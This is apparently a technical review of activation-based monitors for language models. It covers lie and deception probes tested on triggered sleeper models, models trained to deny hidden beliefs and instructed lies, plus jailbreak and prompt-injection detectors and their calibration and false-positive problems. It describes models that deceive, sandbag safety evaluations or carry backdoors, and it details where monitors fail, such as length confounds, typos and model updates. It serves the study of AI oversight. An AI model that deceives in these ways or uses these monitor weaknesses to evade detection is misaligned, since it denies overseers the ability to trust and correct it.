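To separate conflict from error, Nyoma fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter and 345-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Each learned to answer simple questions correctly unless a trigger word came before the question, in which case it answered wrongly. Researchers call such a model a sleeper. A separate copy, the naive liar, learned only the wrong answers.

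| Condition | Trigger in prompt | Answer | Residual rank, GPT-2 small | Residual rank, GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sleeper | No | Right | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Triggered sleeper | Yes | Wrong | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Naive liar | No | Wrong | 0.077 | 0.078 |

The triggered sleeper scored more than twice as high as the naive liar, although both gave the same wrong answers. Nyoma concludes that residual rank tracks conflict with the model's knowledge rather than incorrectness.

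The design controls for incorrectness but not for the trigger, which only the sleeper's lying prompts contain. If a question and its answer take 12 tokens, four singular values fall outside the largest eight, and a three-token trigger would raise that to seven. The two conditions without a trigger score almost the same, as expected if the extra tokens caused the difference. Running the naive liar with the trigger in its prompt would have tested this, but Nyoma did not do so.

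It is also doubtful that the sleeper represents the right answer while giving the wrong one. The logit lens recovered the correct answer from GPT-2's intermediate layers in only 5 to 15% of cases. GPT-2 small still answered an average of 7.7 out of 20 new questions correctly despite the trigger, so the learned behavior of answering wrongly had not fully generalized.

### Instructed lies in three chat models

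Nyoma then tested three chat models without fine-tuning. The prompt set up a story in which the true answer counted as wrong, and told the model to stay in character. The test used only facts that the model got right when asked plainly and lied about in the story.

| Mean residual rank | Honest answer | Lie | Hallucination | Pairs in which the lie scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.160 | 0.227 | 0.208 | 18 of 18 |
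| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.227 | 40 of 40 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.117 | 0.300 | 0.198 | 34 of 34 |

The last column shows what Nyoma calls orientation accuracy, which was 100% in every test, including 25 of 25 pairs on each GPT-2 model. This is not a detection rate, because the rule compares two passes on the same question and the operator must already know that exactly one of them is a lie. If both are honest, the rule still labels one as a lie.

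A deployed model gives one answer to each question, so a monitor would need a threshold that works across questions. Such a threshold exists within the Phi-3 test, where every lie scored higher than every honest answer and hallucination. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, hallucinations also scored higher than honest answers in an unpaired comparison (0.208 against 0.176), so a high score could just mean that the model was unsure. Nyoma reports no false positive rate on ordinary conversations, which vary far more in length than the test prompts.

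The story instruction makes the lying prompts longer, so Nyoma tested the effect of length on Qwen2.5-1.5B by padding the honest prompts for 20 geography facts with a repeated filler word. Their average score rose from 0.160 to 0.179, still below 0.238 for lies, and the lie scored higher in all 20 pairs. But a story instruction adds many different words, which could spread the hidden states over more directions than a repeated word does, even if the answer were true. A harmless story of the same length would be a fairer control. Nyoma did not repeat the test on Phi-3, where the separation was clearest. In a separate experiment with a trained probe, the same kind of padding reduced the AUROC for Qwen-to-Phi-3 transfer from 0.96 to nearly 0.

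A bluffing game gives better evidence. To win, the model had to invent a falsehood and make the user believe it. The control prompt, of nearly the same length, asked it to help a teammate. The lie scored higher than the control for all 24 facts on Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 on Phi-3, and the two remained fully separable when the prompt also told the model to sound natural. The statistic could still reflect the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself. Nyoma tried 35 facts on each model and kept only those on which the model lied, so the discarded facts may include cases where it received the same instruction but told the truth. Comparing those cases with the lies would help separate the effect of the instruction from that of lying.

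These results come from models of at most 7 billion parameters and from questions with short, well-known answers. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that results may be weaker elsewhere. Long and colleagues plotted the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B along the two directions of greatest variance. True and false statements about cities formed separate clusters, even when the prompt told the model to lie. For more varied claims the clusters overlapped, which they attribute to differences in wording that dominate the variance. Residual rank summarises the whole spectrum, so differences in wording could hide a lie there too. In addition, all the lies in *Rift* followed training or an instruction. Under social pressure alone, Qwen gave in on only 1 of 27 facts.

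### Faulty rules in quirky models

A model can also give wrong answers because it follows a faulty rule, with no intent to deceive. Johnston and colleagues studied this with "quirky" models, which answer correctly for characters like Alice but follow a faulty rule for characters like Bob. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each task and calibrated detectors on easy Alice questions. They then tested whether Bob questions scored higher than Alice questions on hard examples with new names.

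Each detector pairs a feature with an anomaly score. The features include activations, the estimated effect of each attention head on the model's choice between yes and no, and "probe shift", the estimated effect of changes inside the network on a probe that predicts the model's answer. One such score, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

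| Mean AUROC over tasks | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attention-head effects, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Count of sparse-autoencoder features absent from trusted data | – | 0.737 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | 0.642 | – |
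| Sensitivity to rephrasing the question | 0.506 | – |

Another method, quantum entropy, also uses the unlabelled test data to find directions with unexpectedly high variance. It reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, but an operator could use it only after collecting suspicious traffic.

The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| AUROC, averaged over detectors | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
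|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

The best detector for each arithmetic task reached at least 0.976 on both models. Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for hemispheres or science questions, which explains some of the near-chance results. But it did learn the rule for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still failed on those tasks.

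The detectors seem to respond to Bob's context or way of answering, whether or not his answer is wrong. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, and detectors that responded to errors should work better on questions where it doesn't. With Mahalanobis distance on activations, AUROC was lower on those questions (0.790 for Mistral and 0.712 for Llama) than on questions where Alice and Bob agree (0.828 and 0.750).

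Part of this result comes from the name itself, since Mahalanobis distance did much worse on many tasks when the names varied. It improved only on modular addition, where Mistral had barely learned Bob's rule. A model that follows Bob's rule may also never compute the right answer, so even a perfect score would not show that the model was knowingly wrong.

The detectors' success depended on how far apart the Alice and Bob activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the two groups' averages by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

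To see why in a simplified case, suppose that all 4,096 coordinates are independent and have variance 1. At a ratio of 0.01, the averages are 6.4 standard deviations apart, so a probe that had learned the direction between them would make almost no errors. A distance monitor doesn't use that direction and adds up the variation in all 4,096 coordinates. The squared distance from the Alice average is about 4,096 for Alice prompts, with a standard deviation of about 91. It is only 41 higher on average for Bob prompts, so the AUROC is about 0.62. At a ratio of 0.1, the gap is 410 and the AUROC exceeds 0.99.

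Switching to another activation score would help little. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the autoencoder count. It correlated less with the AUROC of attention-head effects, at 0.60, but simply combining those effects with activations did not improve detection. Because no detector worked on every model and task, Johnston and colleagues suggest these methods for low-stakes uses and think high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests.

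### Wrong answers the model may believe

Min and colleagues tested whether LCF, their monitor of changes between layers, could predict wrong answers. They used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and calibrated the monitor on other questions from the same set.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 29.1% | 40.1% | 38.4% |
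| AUROC for wrong answers | 0.567 | 0.580 | 0.475 |
| Correct answers in the lowest-scoring quarter | 35.8% | 48.0% | 37.7% |
| Correct answers in the highest-scoring quarter | 21.0% | 30.2% | 42.9% |
| Spread of scores across layers, right answers | 0.666 | 0.678 | 0.806 |
| Spread of scores across layers, wrong answers | 0.754 | 0.721 | 0.801 |

The AUROCs are close to chance, and no single layer exceeded 0.62. This is unsurprising because LCF reads the prompt before the model answers, and a question about a misconception may not look unusual. The models also answered most questions wrongly. If the calibration set included those questions, as it appears to have done, questions that the models got wrong would have counted as normal.

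Min and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing displacement from dispersion. An attack displaces the profile of layer scores, moving it away from the usual average, whereas a wrong answer, they argue, disperses it, so that some layers score high and others low. With four layers, the scores (2, 2, 2, 2) would be displaced and (2, −2, 2, −2) dispersed.

The evidence for this is weak, since the difference in spread was clearly significant only on Llama and absent on Gemma. LCF's distance should also already respond to dispersion. If every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.5, the dispersed profile has a distance of 5.7 and the displaced one 2.5, because correlated layers seldom move in opposite directions. A simpler explanation is that right and wrong answers differ too little in spread for any such score to separate them well. In either case, the test concerns errors, and a model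 that answers with a misconception may believe it, so a better AUROC would not have shown that LCF detects lies.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced an influential design for trained deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained several kinds of probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. Logistic regression worked best.

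The training data consist of factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The probe learns from the activations of a few tokens at one layer, then averages its score over all the tokens of a new answer. The threshold is meant to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

The original detection rate was at least 96% at that false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce it only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each answer. When they set the threshold as described, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

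Probes do worse on kinds of lies they were not trained on. The benchmark Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) has 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on instructed lies have near-chance balanced accuracy on most of these datasets when the threshold flags 1% of ordinary answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged.

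*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared such transfer with training on the same kind of lie. The table shows the results from about two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1 24B.

| AUROC | Logistic probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on half of the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
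| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probes in the last column also had an advantage in their input, because the experimenters first asked the model whether it had been deceptive. Their results show that the activations often contain enough information to sort the answers, but a direction that separates one kind of lie can rank another kind backwards. No layer was best for every dataset. One-fifth of the way through the network, the logistic probe scored 0.64 on wrong choices, twice its score deeper in the network.

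Designing probes for specific types of deception has helped only partly. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe designed for a given type ranked among the top three for that type in 8 of 16 cases.

### Lies in the same words as honest answers

The denied-knowledge part of Liars' Bench is the closest test of whether a detector picks up a model's knowledge. Each lie in it is a response denying knowledge of the answer to a hazardous question that the model has answered correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's own probe has an AUROC of 0.12 on this part for Llama 3.3 70B. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way at the middle layer and got 0.936, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. The lies scored above most honest answers in the dataset but below the top 1% of ordinary answers.

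Even the ranking may have little to do with knowledge. In 125 of the 139 lies, the model denies knowing the answer, while in most honest replies it claims to know it. Checking only whether the reply is a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Llama produced 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They tested role-play directions, each the difference between the model's average activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. The three main directions scored 0.712 to 0.721, no better than the best random directions, which reached 0.733.

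Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction without using any lies. Claude Opus, an AI assistant, wrote 60 questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could. The researchers put the same denial after each question and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's.

| AUROC on nearly identical replies | Llama 70B | Mistral 24B | Qwen 72B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
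| Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |
| Upper end of the range for random directions | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |

The direction works on Llama and Mistral, barely on Qwen, and not on Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies. It may partly reflect topic, since the lies and the honest denials answer different questions. It is also a weak monitor. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each Llama dataset, the knowledge direction caught 21% of lies on average, the supervised probe 32%, and the best role-play direction 47%.

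### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tested lies that came from training. Their 13 models, based on the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, have a hidden belief that they reveal in their written reasoning but deny in their answers. For example, one assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

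They compared an Apollo-style probe with two methods that use follow-up questions. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activation at the yes or no it gives when asked whether it lied. The other method uses the model's probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

| Balanced accuracy (AUROC) | Prompted lies | Models trained to lie |
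|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.75) |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.75) |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.62) |

The Apollo-style probe still scores many lies higher than honest answers, but few lies reach the threshold. If it flagged 1% of honest answers here too, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only about 5% of lies.

The probes seem to fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues also prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender. The Apollo-style probe was near chance even on that model, so it had trouble with this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 there, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened its signal.

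Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, every detector tended to be better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues did not test whether this also holds for models trained to lie.

A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie, higher than any other detector. Part of that lead arose because the experimenters had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

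## False positives, calibration and misleading benchmarks

Many tests of activation monitors use about as many attacks as ordinary inputs. In real traffic, attacks may be thousands of times rarer, so a false positive rate that looks tolerable in a test can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are hostile, and its monitor detects 95% of the hostile ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, then depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

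| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 95 | about 125,000 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Min and colleagues measured about the false-positive rate in the first row for their monitor, LCF, on clean prompts in the backdoor test on Llama-3-8B. At that rate, there are roughly 1,300 false alarms for every true one. Better detection would hardly help, since catching all 100 attacks would add five true alarms without reducing the false ones.

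If a share $\pi$ of requests is hostile, $T$ is the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

An alarm multiplies the odds that a request is hostile by $T/F$. That factor is 7.6 in the first row and 950 in the third, but the odds before the alarm are 1 to 9,999.

A monitor with a 12.5% false positive rate should therefore not block requests on its own, but it can serve as the first stage of a longer procedure. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) lists passing the case to a stronger verifier or a human reviewer among the possible responses to an alarm. In the example, the monitor would pass on about 125,000 requests, so the second check would run 87.5% less often than if it covered every request.

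Suppose this check detects 90% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless requests. If it ran on all the traffic, it would catch 90 attacks and raise 1,000 false alarms. Running it only on the requests that the monitor flags would catch about 86 attacks and raise 125 false alarms, for a precision of about 41%.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. A harmless but unusual question about computer security might mislead both, which would raise the number of false alarms. The first stage also has to use much less compute than the second. The difference norm requires running a second language model on every prompt, so using it as the first stage saves little when the check it avoids needs about the same amount of compute.

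### Good ranking, weak alarms

A high AUROC does not guarantee useful alarms, as Xu's Dartmouth thesis, *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, illustrates. Xu attached optimised suffixes to 800 harmful prompts and gave them to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The detector had to distinguish compliant answers from refusals. It averaged the hidden states of the first eight answer tokens, then compared the average's distances to the five nearest refusals in the training data with its distances to the five nearest compliant answers.

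The test set contained 226 refusals and 14 compliant answers. AUROC was 0.960, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all detection rates, was 0.587. A random score would have an AUPRC of about 0.06, the share of compliant answers in the test set.

Xu also reports an accuracy of 0.883 and an F1 score of 0.481. Together these imply 13 detections, one miss and 27 false alarms, so only about one alarm in three was real. A detector that never raised an alarm would have had a higher accuracy, 94%.

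The imbalance between the classes is enough to explain the weak precision, which Xu attributes to the wide scatter of the compliant answers. The same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of 89% if refusals and compliant answers were equally common, and 0.08% if only one answer in 10,000 were compliant. AUPRC reflects a weakness that AUROC does not, but like precision, it applies only to the mixture of cases in the test.

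AUROC can also understate differences between monitors. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tested trained detectors of unsafe prompts on nine models. Its method had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.941 for the best single-layer probe. At a false positive rate of 3%, the method detected 64% of unsafe prompts, while the probe detected 56%.

AUROC and performance at a chosen threshold can move in opposite directions. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) retrained a monitor that predicts refusals, using an objective that rewards good ranking only at low false positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant for 10% false positives, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false positives fell. Gao had already seen the test results before trying this, and a similar change aimed at 5% made detection worse, so the experiment shows only that such reversals can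 happen.

### What 200 clean prompts can support

To get a false positive rate of 10%, an operator can set the threshold so that 20 of 200 clean prompts exceed it. The standard error of the resulting rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{200}} \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2 percentage points. The true rate could easily lie anywhere from 6 to 14%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying at or below 10% can let at most 12 of the 200 prompts exceed the threshold.

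For a target of 0.1%, 200 prompts are far too few, because on average only 0.2 of them should exceed the threshold. The best the operator can do is to set it at the highest clean score. This threshold is too low whenever all the clean scores happen to fall below the level that a share $\alpha$ of clean inputs exceeds, where $\alpha$ is the target rate. With $m$ independent prompts, that happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. Gao requires this probability to be at most 5%, which gives

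$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Target false positive rate | Clean examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With 200 benign examples, the lowest false positive rate an operator can guarantee with 95% confidence is about 1.5%. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 200 scores would keep the false positive rate at or below 0.1% only 18% of the time.

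These sample sizes are minimums. A threshold at the highest of 59 scores has an expected false positive rate of 1.7%, well below the 5% allowed, so it misses attacks that a lower threshold would catch. With more examples, the operator can choose a threshold with a false positive rate closer to 5%.

### Why LCF missed its target

Min and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 10% with LCF. LCF flagged 12 to 22% of clean prompts, depending on the model and the type of threat. They attribute the excess to random variation with only 200 calibration examples.

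Of the 56 backdoor tests, 53 had false positive rates above 10%, one had a rate of exactly 10% and two had rates below it. Random variation should produce rates below 10% about as often as above it, so a systematic cause seems likely, although the tests may share clean prompts and so repeat the same chance error.

One possible explanation is that LCF's averages for each coordinate include the calibration example being scored. Each example shifts those averages towards itself, so it looks more normal than a new prompt would.

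The effect on each coordinate is tiny, but LCF sums over thousands of coordinates. With 200 examples and 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, the diagonal distance at one layer averages about 63.8 for a calibration example and 64.5 for a new clean prompt. The normal spread is only about 0.7, so new prompts would average nearly one standard deviation too far out. Real coordinates are correlated, which widens the spread and makes the shift smaller by comparison. An operator could avoid the problem by estimating the averages on one set of clean prompts and setting the threshold on another.

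Calibrating on the wrong kind of text causes a larger error, which more examples cannot fix. LCF's calibration on general instructions did not transfer to emails or code questions. The thresholds for those two settings also differed in Min and colleagues' examples for Gemma-2, at 5.75 for emails and 7.82 for code questions. One harmless code question scored 6.12, so the email threshold would have wrongly flagged it.

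Trained monitors can also exceed their calibrated false positive rate on new tasks. Gao tested several on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the results of an agent's tool calls contain planted instructions. For a monitor applied to the last token, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set a threshold that would keep the false positive rate below 10% with 95% confidence. On new tasks, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%.

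### Many chances to raise an alarm

A monitor that scores every step of a task has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step has a false positive rate $p$ and the errors are independent, a harmless task with $n$ steps sets off at least one alarm with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If false positives are independent, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per step would raise at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless 10-step runs and 64% of 20-step runs. Monitors that score every token need far lower rates. A rate of 0.1% per token would produce a false alarm in 39% of harmless 500-token answers, and keeping that figure to 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 50,000 tokens.

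Neighbouring scores tend to rise and fall together, so the false positive rate per task is usually lower than it would be if the scores were independent. If every step in a task is classified the same way, the rate per task equals the rate per step, $p$. The rate per step therefore doesn't determine the rate per task, which an operator has to measure directly. One way is to take the highest score in each harmless task and use these maximums to set the threshold.

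Each task then counts as a single calibration example, however many steps it has. This limited Gao's evaluation on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that use web software. The test runs contained 2,237 steps, but the calibration set had only 23 independent harmless task templates, too few to guarantee even a 10% false-positive rate. The monitor therefore had no usable threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.874.

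The AgentDojo experiment grouped ten attempts at each task together. A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts. At the threshold for a 5% false positive rate per task, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once. Ten chances of a false alarm per task require a higher threshold, which makes attacks harder to catch. A system that made one attempt per task would need a separate calibration and could give a quite different result.

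### Updates to the model

A threshold can also become wrong when the model changes. If an update shifts each of 4,096 independent coordinates by a tenth of its normal standard deviation, the average squared diagonal distance rises from 4,096 to 4,137. The normal standard deviation of that distance is about 91, so the shift would raise a 10% false positive rate to about 20%. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation would raise it to about 70%. Distance monitors are sensitive to such shifts because they add up small deviations in every coordinate.

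*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how 12 kinds of update affect linear probes, using two models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model through a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning an already quantised model did so in 54%.

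Detection at low false positive rates again fell more than AUROC did. For the probe that detects harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the median detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. This detection rate is calculated with a threshold that is reset after each update, so it leaves out the extra false alarms that an unchanged threshold would cause.

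New probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so most of the information was still there but encoded differently. Duan could also repair the old probes without labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models and used the paired activations to fit a map back to the old activation space. This was enough in all 111 cases that needed repair.

Duan did not test summary statistics, but a calibrated formula should be easier to maintain. The operator can run the clean prompts through the new model and recompute the averages and the threshold. If what users ask changes, the operator needs to recalibrate with fresh clean prompts. When attacks are rare, the daily share of requests that raise an alarm is almost the same as the false positive rate, so a lasting rise may mean that the calibration is out of date. It could also mean an increase in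 attacks, which the operator can check by reading a sample of the alarms.

### What a benchmark rewards

Calibration cannot fix a monitor that has learned to detect the wrong thing. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) show this in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, using a model that operates websites from screenshots. They placed a banner with a malicious instruction on one page of each browsing task and trained a linear probe to separate these pages from clean ones. They then replaced the banner's content but kept its position, size, font and colour.

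| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless command | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish the malicious instruction from gibberish, so its near-perfect score mostly reflects the presence of a text banner. The score of 0.718 against harmless commands may reflect some sensitivity to meaning, but that comparison used only five commands and 20 test tasks. Li and colleagues also tried a summary statistic, the norm of the average image-token vector divided by the norm of the deviations from it. Even at its best layer, it reached only 0.634 on the malicious banner.

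A banner is one of several differences that can separate attacks from normal inputs in a benchmark. Each calls for its own control.

| Unwanted difference | Control |
|---|---|
| Length | Compare prompts of similar length, and test how well length alone separates the classes |
| Format | Put harmless or scrambled text in the same place as the attack |
| Topic | Use hard negatives, such as harmless questions about the same subjects |
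| Corpus of origin | Test on a dataset that supplied no training data |
| Prompt template | Keep all variants of a template or task on one side of the train-test split |

Matched pairs control several of these because both versions of a prompt share the same topic and source. But the attack usually adds text, so length and format still differ. Li and colleagues also planted instructions in the text of web pages and in tool results, where their probes reached AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier using four numbers, including the difference in length between the altered prompt and its clean original, reached 1.000 on both. This was guaranteed, because that difference is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attack. A deployed monitor would not have the clean original, but the result shows that a classifier can score perfectly on these pairs without using the content of the attack.

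They then inserted harmless text of about the same length. The probes ranked it above the malicious text in 70% of tasks for web pages and 85% for tool results. Min and colleagues' injection test lacks this control.

Benchmarks also tend to contain tidier text than real users write. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi added about three common typos to each message without changing its meaning. The typos lowered detection at a 1% false positive rate by 12 percentage points for a prompt-injection probe that reads a single token position, and recalibration alone did not restore the detection rate. LCF also reads a single position, so it would be worth testing the same way.

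Topic can reverse a result, and may have done so when harmless questions on sensitive subjects scored higher than harmful requests on entropy trends. The effect of the source dataset is harder to notice. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only harmless prompts, a classifier can succeed by recognising the dataset. This may have happened where the Pile supplied the harmless class. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) identifies features whose apparent connection to attacks depends on the mix of datasets rather than on meaning. The remedy is to hold out one entire dataset at a time and test on it. With 18 datasets, Fomin found that ordinary splits overstated the AUROC of activation classifiers by 8.4 percentage points.

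Label-free monitors have this problem too. If the calibration prompts come from one collection and the attacks from another, a distance monitor may only measure how far apart the collections are. Comparing the attacks with harmless prompts from the same source would show how much of the distance remains when the source is held constant.

An ordinary split can also favour a method that does slightly worse on benchmarks left out of training. Sim and Park compared classifiers that use a fitted linear boundary at each layer with classifiers that use only the distances to the average safe and average unsafe activation. On an ordinary split of seven benchmarks, the linear classifiers had an AUROC of 0.950 and the distance classifiers 0.883. When Sim and Park left each of the three hardest benchmarks out of training in turn and tested on it, the distance classifiers did slightly better, at 0.837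 against 0.825. The distance classifiers also detected more unsafe prompts at a 5% false positive rate (38% against 34%), though both figures are low for a safety monitor.

Repeated templates and tasks can cause a similar error within a single dataset. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict that an agent will take an unsafe action, using only cases in which the agent has already seen the attack. A logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.853 under ordinary cross-validation but 0.795 when no user task appeared in both training and test data. The effect was smaller in the refusal data that Gao studied, where 207 of the 969 test requests also occurred in the training set. Removing them left AUROC about the same and lowered detection at the 5% threshold by only about one percentage point.

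## Comparison with trained probes on accuracy, labels and cost

A linear probe reads the same activations as a summary statistic and takes very little computation, so the statistic needs an advantage other than low compute to be worth using. Few experiments compare the two directly. Most published comparisons use a more complicated trained detector instead of a linear probe, or use test prompts that closely resemble the training prompts.

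### How a linear probe learns

A linear probe converts the hidden state $h_t$ of token $t$ into an estimated probability of harm,

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ contains one weight per coordinate and $b$ is a constant. The quantity $w \cdot h_t + b$ is called the logit, and it is positive when the probability exceeds 0.5.

Training needs examples with a label $y$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The loss on one example is

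$$-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p),$$

which is small when the probe is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the weights in many small steps. For a single example, each step adds $\eta\,(y-p)\,h$ to the weights, where $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose the hidden state is (2, −1), the weights are (0.5, 0.2) and the constant is 0. The logit is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. If the example is harmful, a step of size 0.1 changes the weights to (0.562, 0.169) and the constant to 0.031, which raises the probability to 0.73. Kramár and colleagues go through the whole training set 1,000 times in this way, using a refined version of gradient descent.

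A monitor that can interrupt an answer needs a score at every token, but labels usually describe a whole exchange. If two exchanges open with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) make two changes to avoid this. They average the logits over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't raise an alarm, and they weight each position's loss in proportion to the exponential of its averaged logit. If three positions have averaged logits of −4, −3 and 3, the third receives 99.7% of the weight. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore hardly affects training, but a single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange affects it strongly.

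They tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from a model. The threshold allowed a 0.1% refusal rate on ordinary WildChat conversations. A probe reading every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe beat a small language model fine-tuned for the task and almost matched one about three times as large, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

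### LCF against detectors trained with labels

Min and colleagues compared LCF, their monitor of changes between layers, with a trained detector called LLMScan on the same prompts. To measure cause and effect inside the model, LLMScan skips each layer in turn and records how the scores for the first answer token change. It also replaces the prompt's tokens one at a time and records how attention changes. A small neural network, trained separately for each model and type of attack, then classifies the prompt from these measurements.

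| AUROC | LCF, three jailbreak types (mean) | LLMScan, three jailbreak types (mean) | LCF, plain harmful requests | LLMScan, plain harmful requests | Mean gap over all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.647 | 0.986 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.945 | 0.998 | 0.805 | 0.988 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.981 | 0.03 |

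Labels help most on plain harmful requests, which have no strange framing to make them look abnormal. Min and colleagues emphasise that the gap shrinks as models get larger. However, only the two Qwen models allow a size comparison within one family, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

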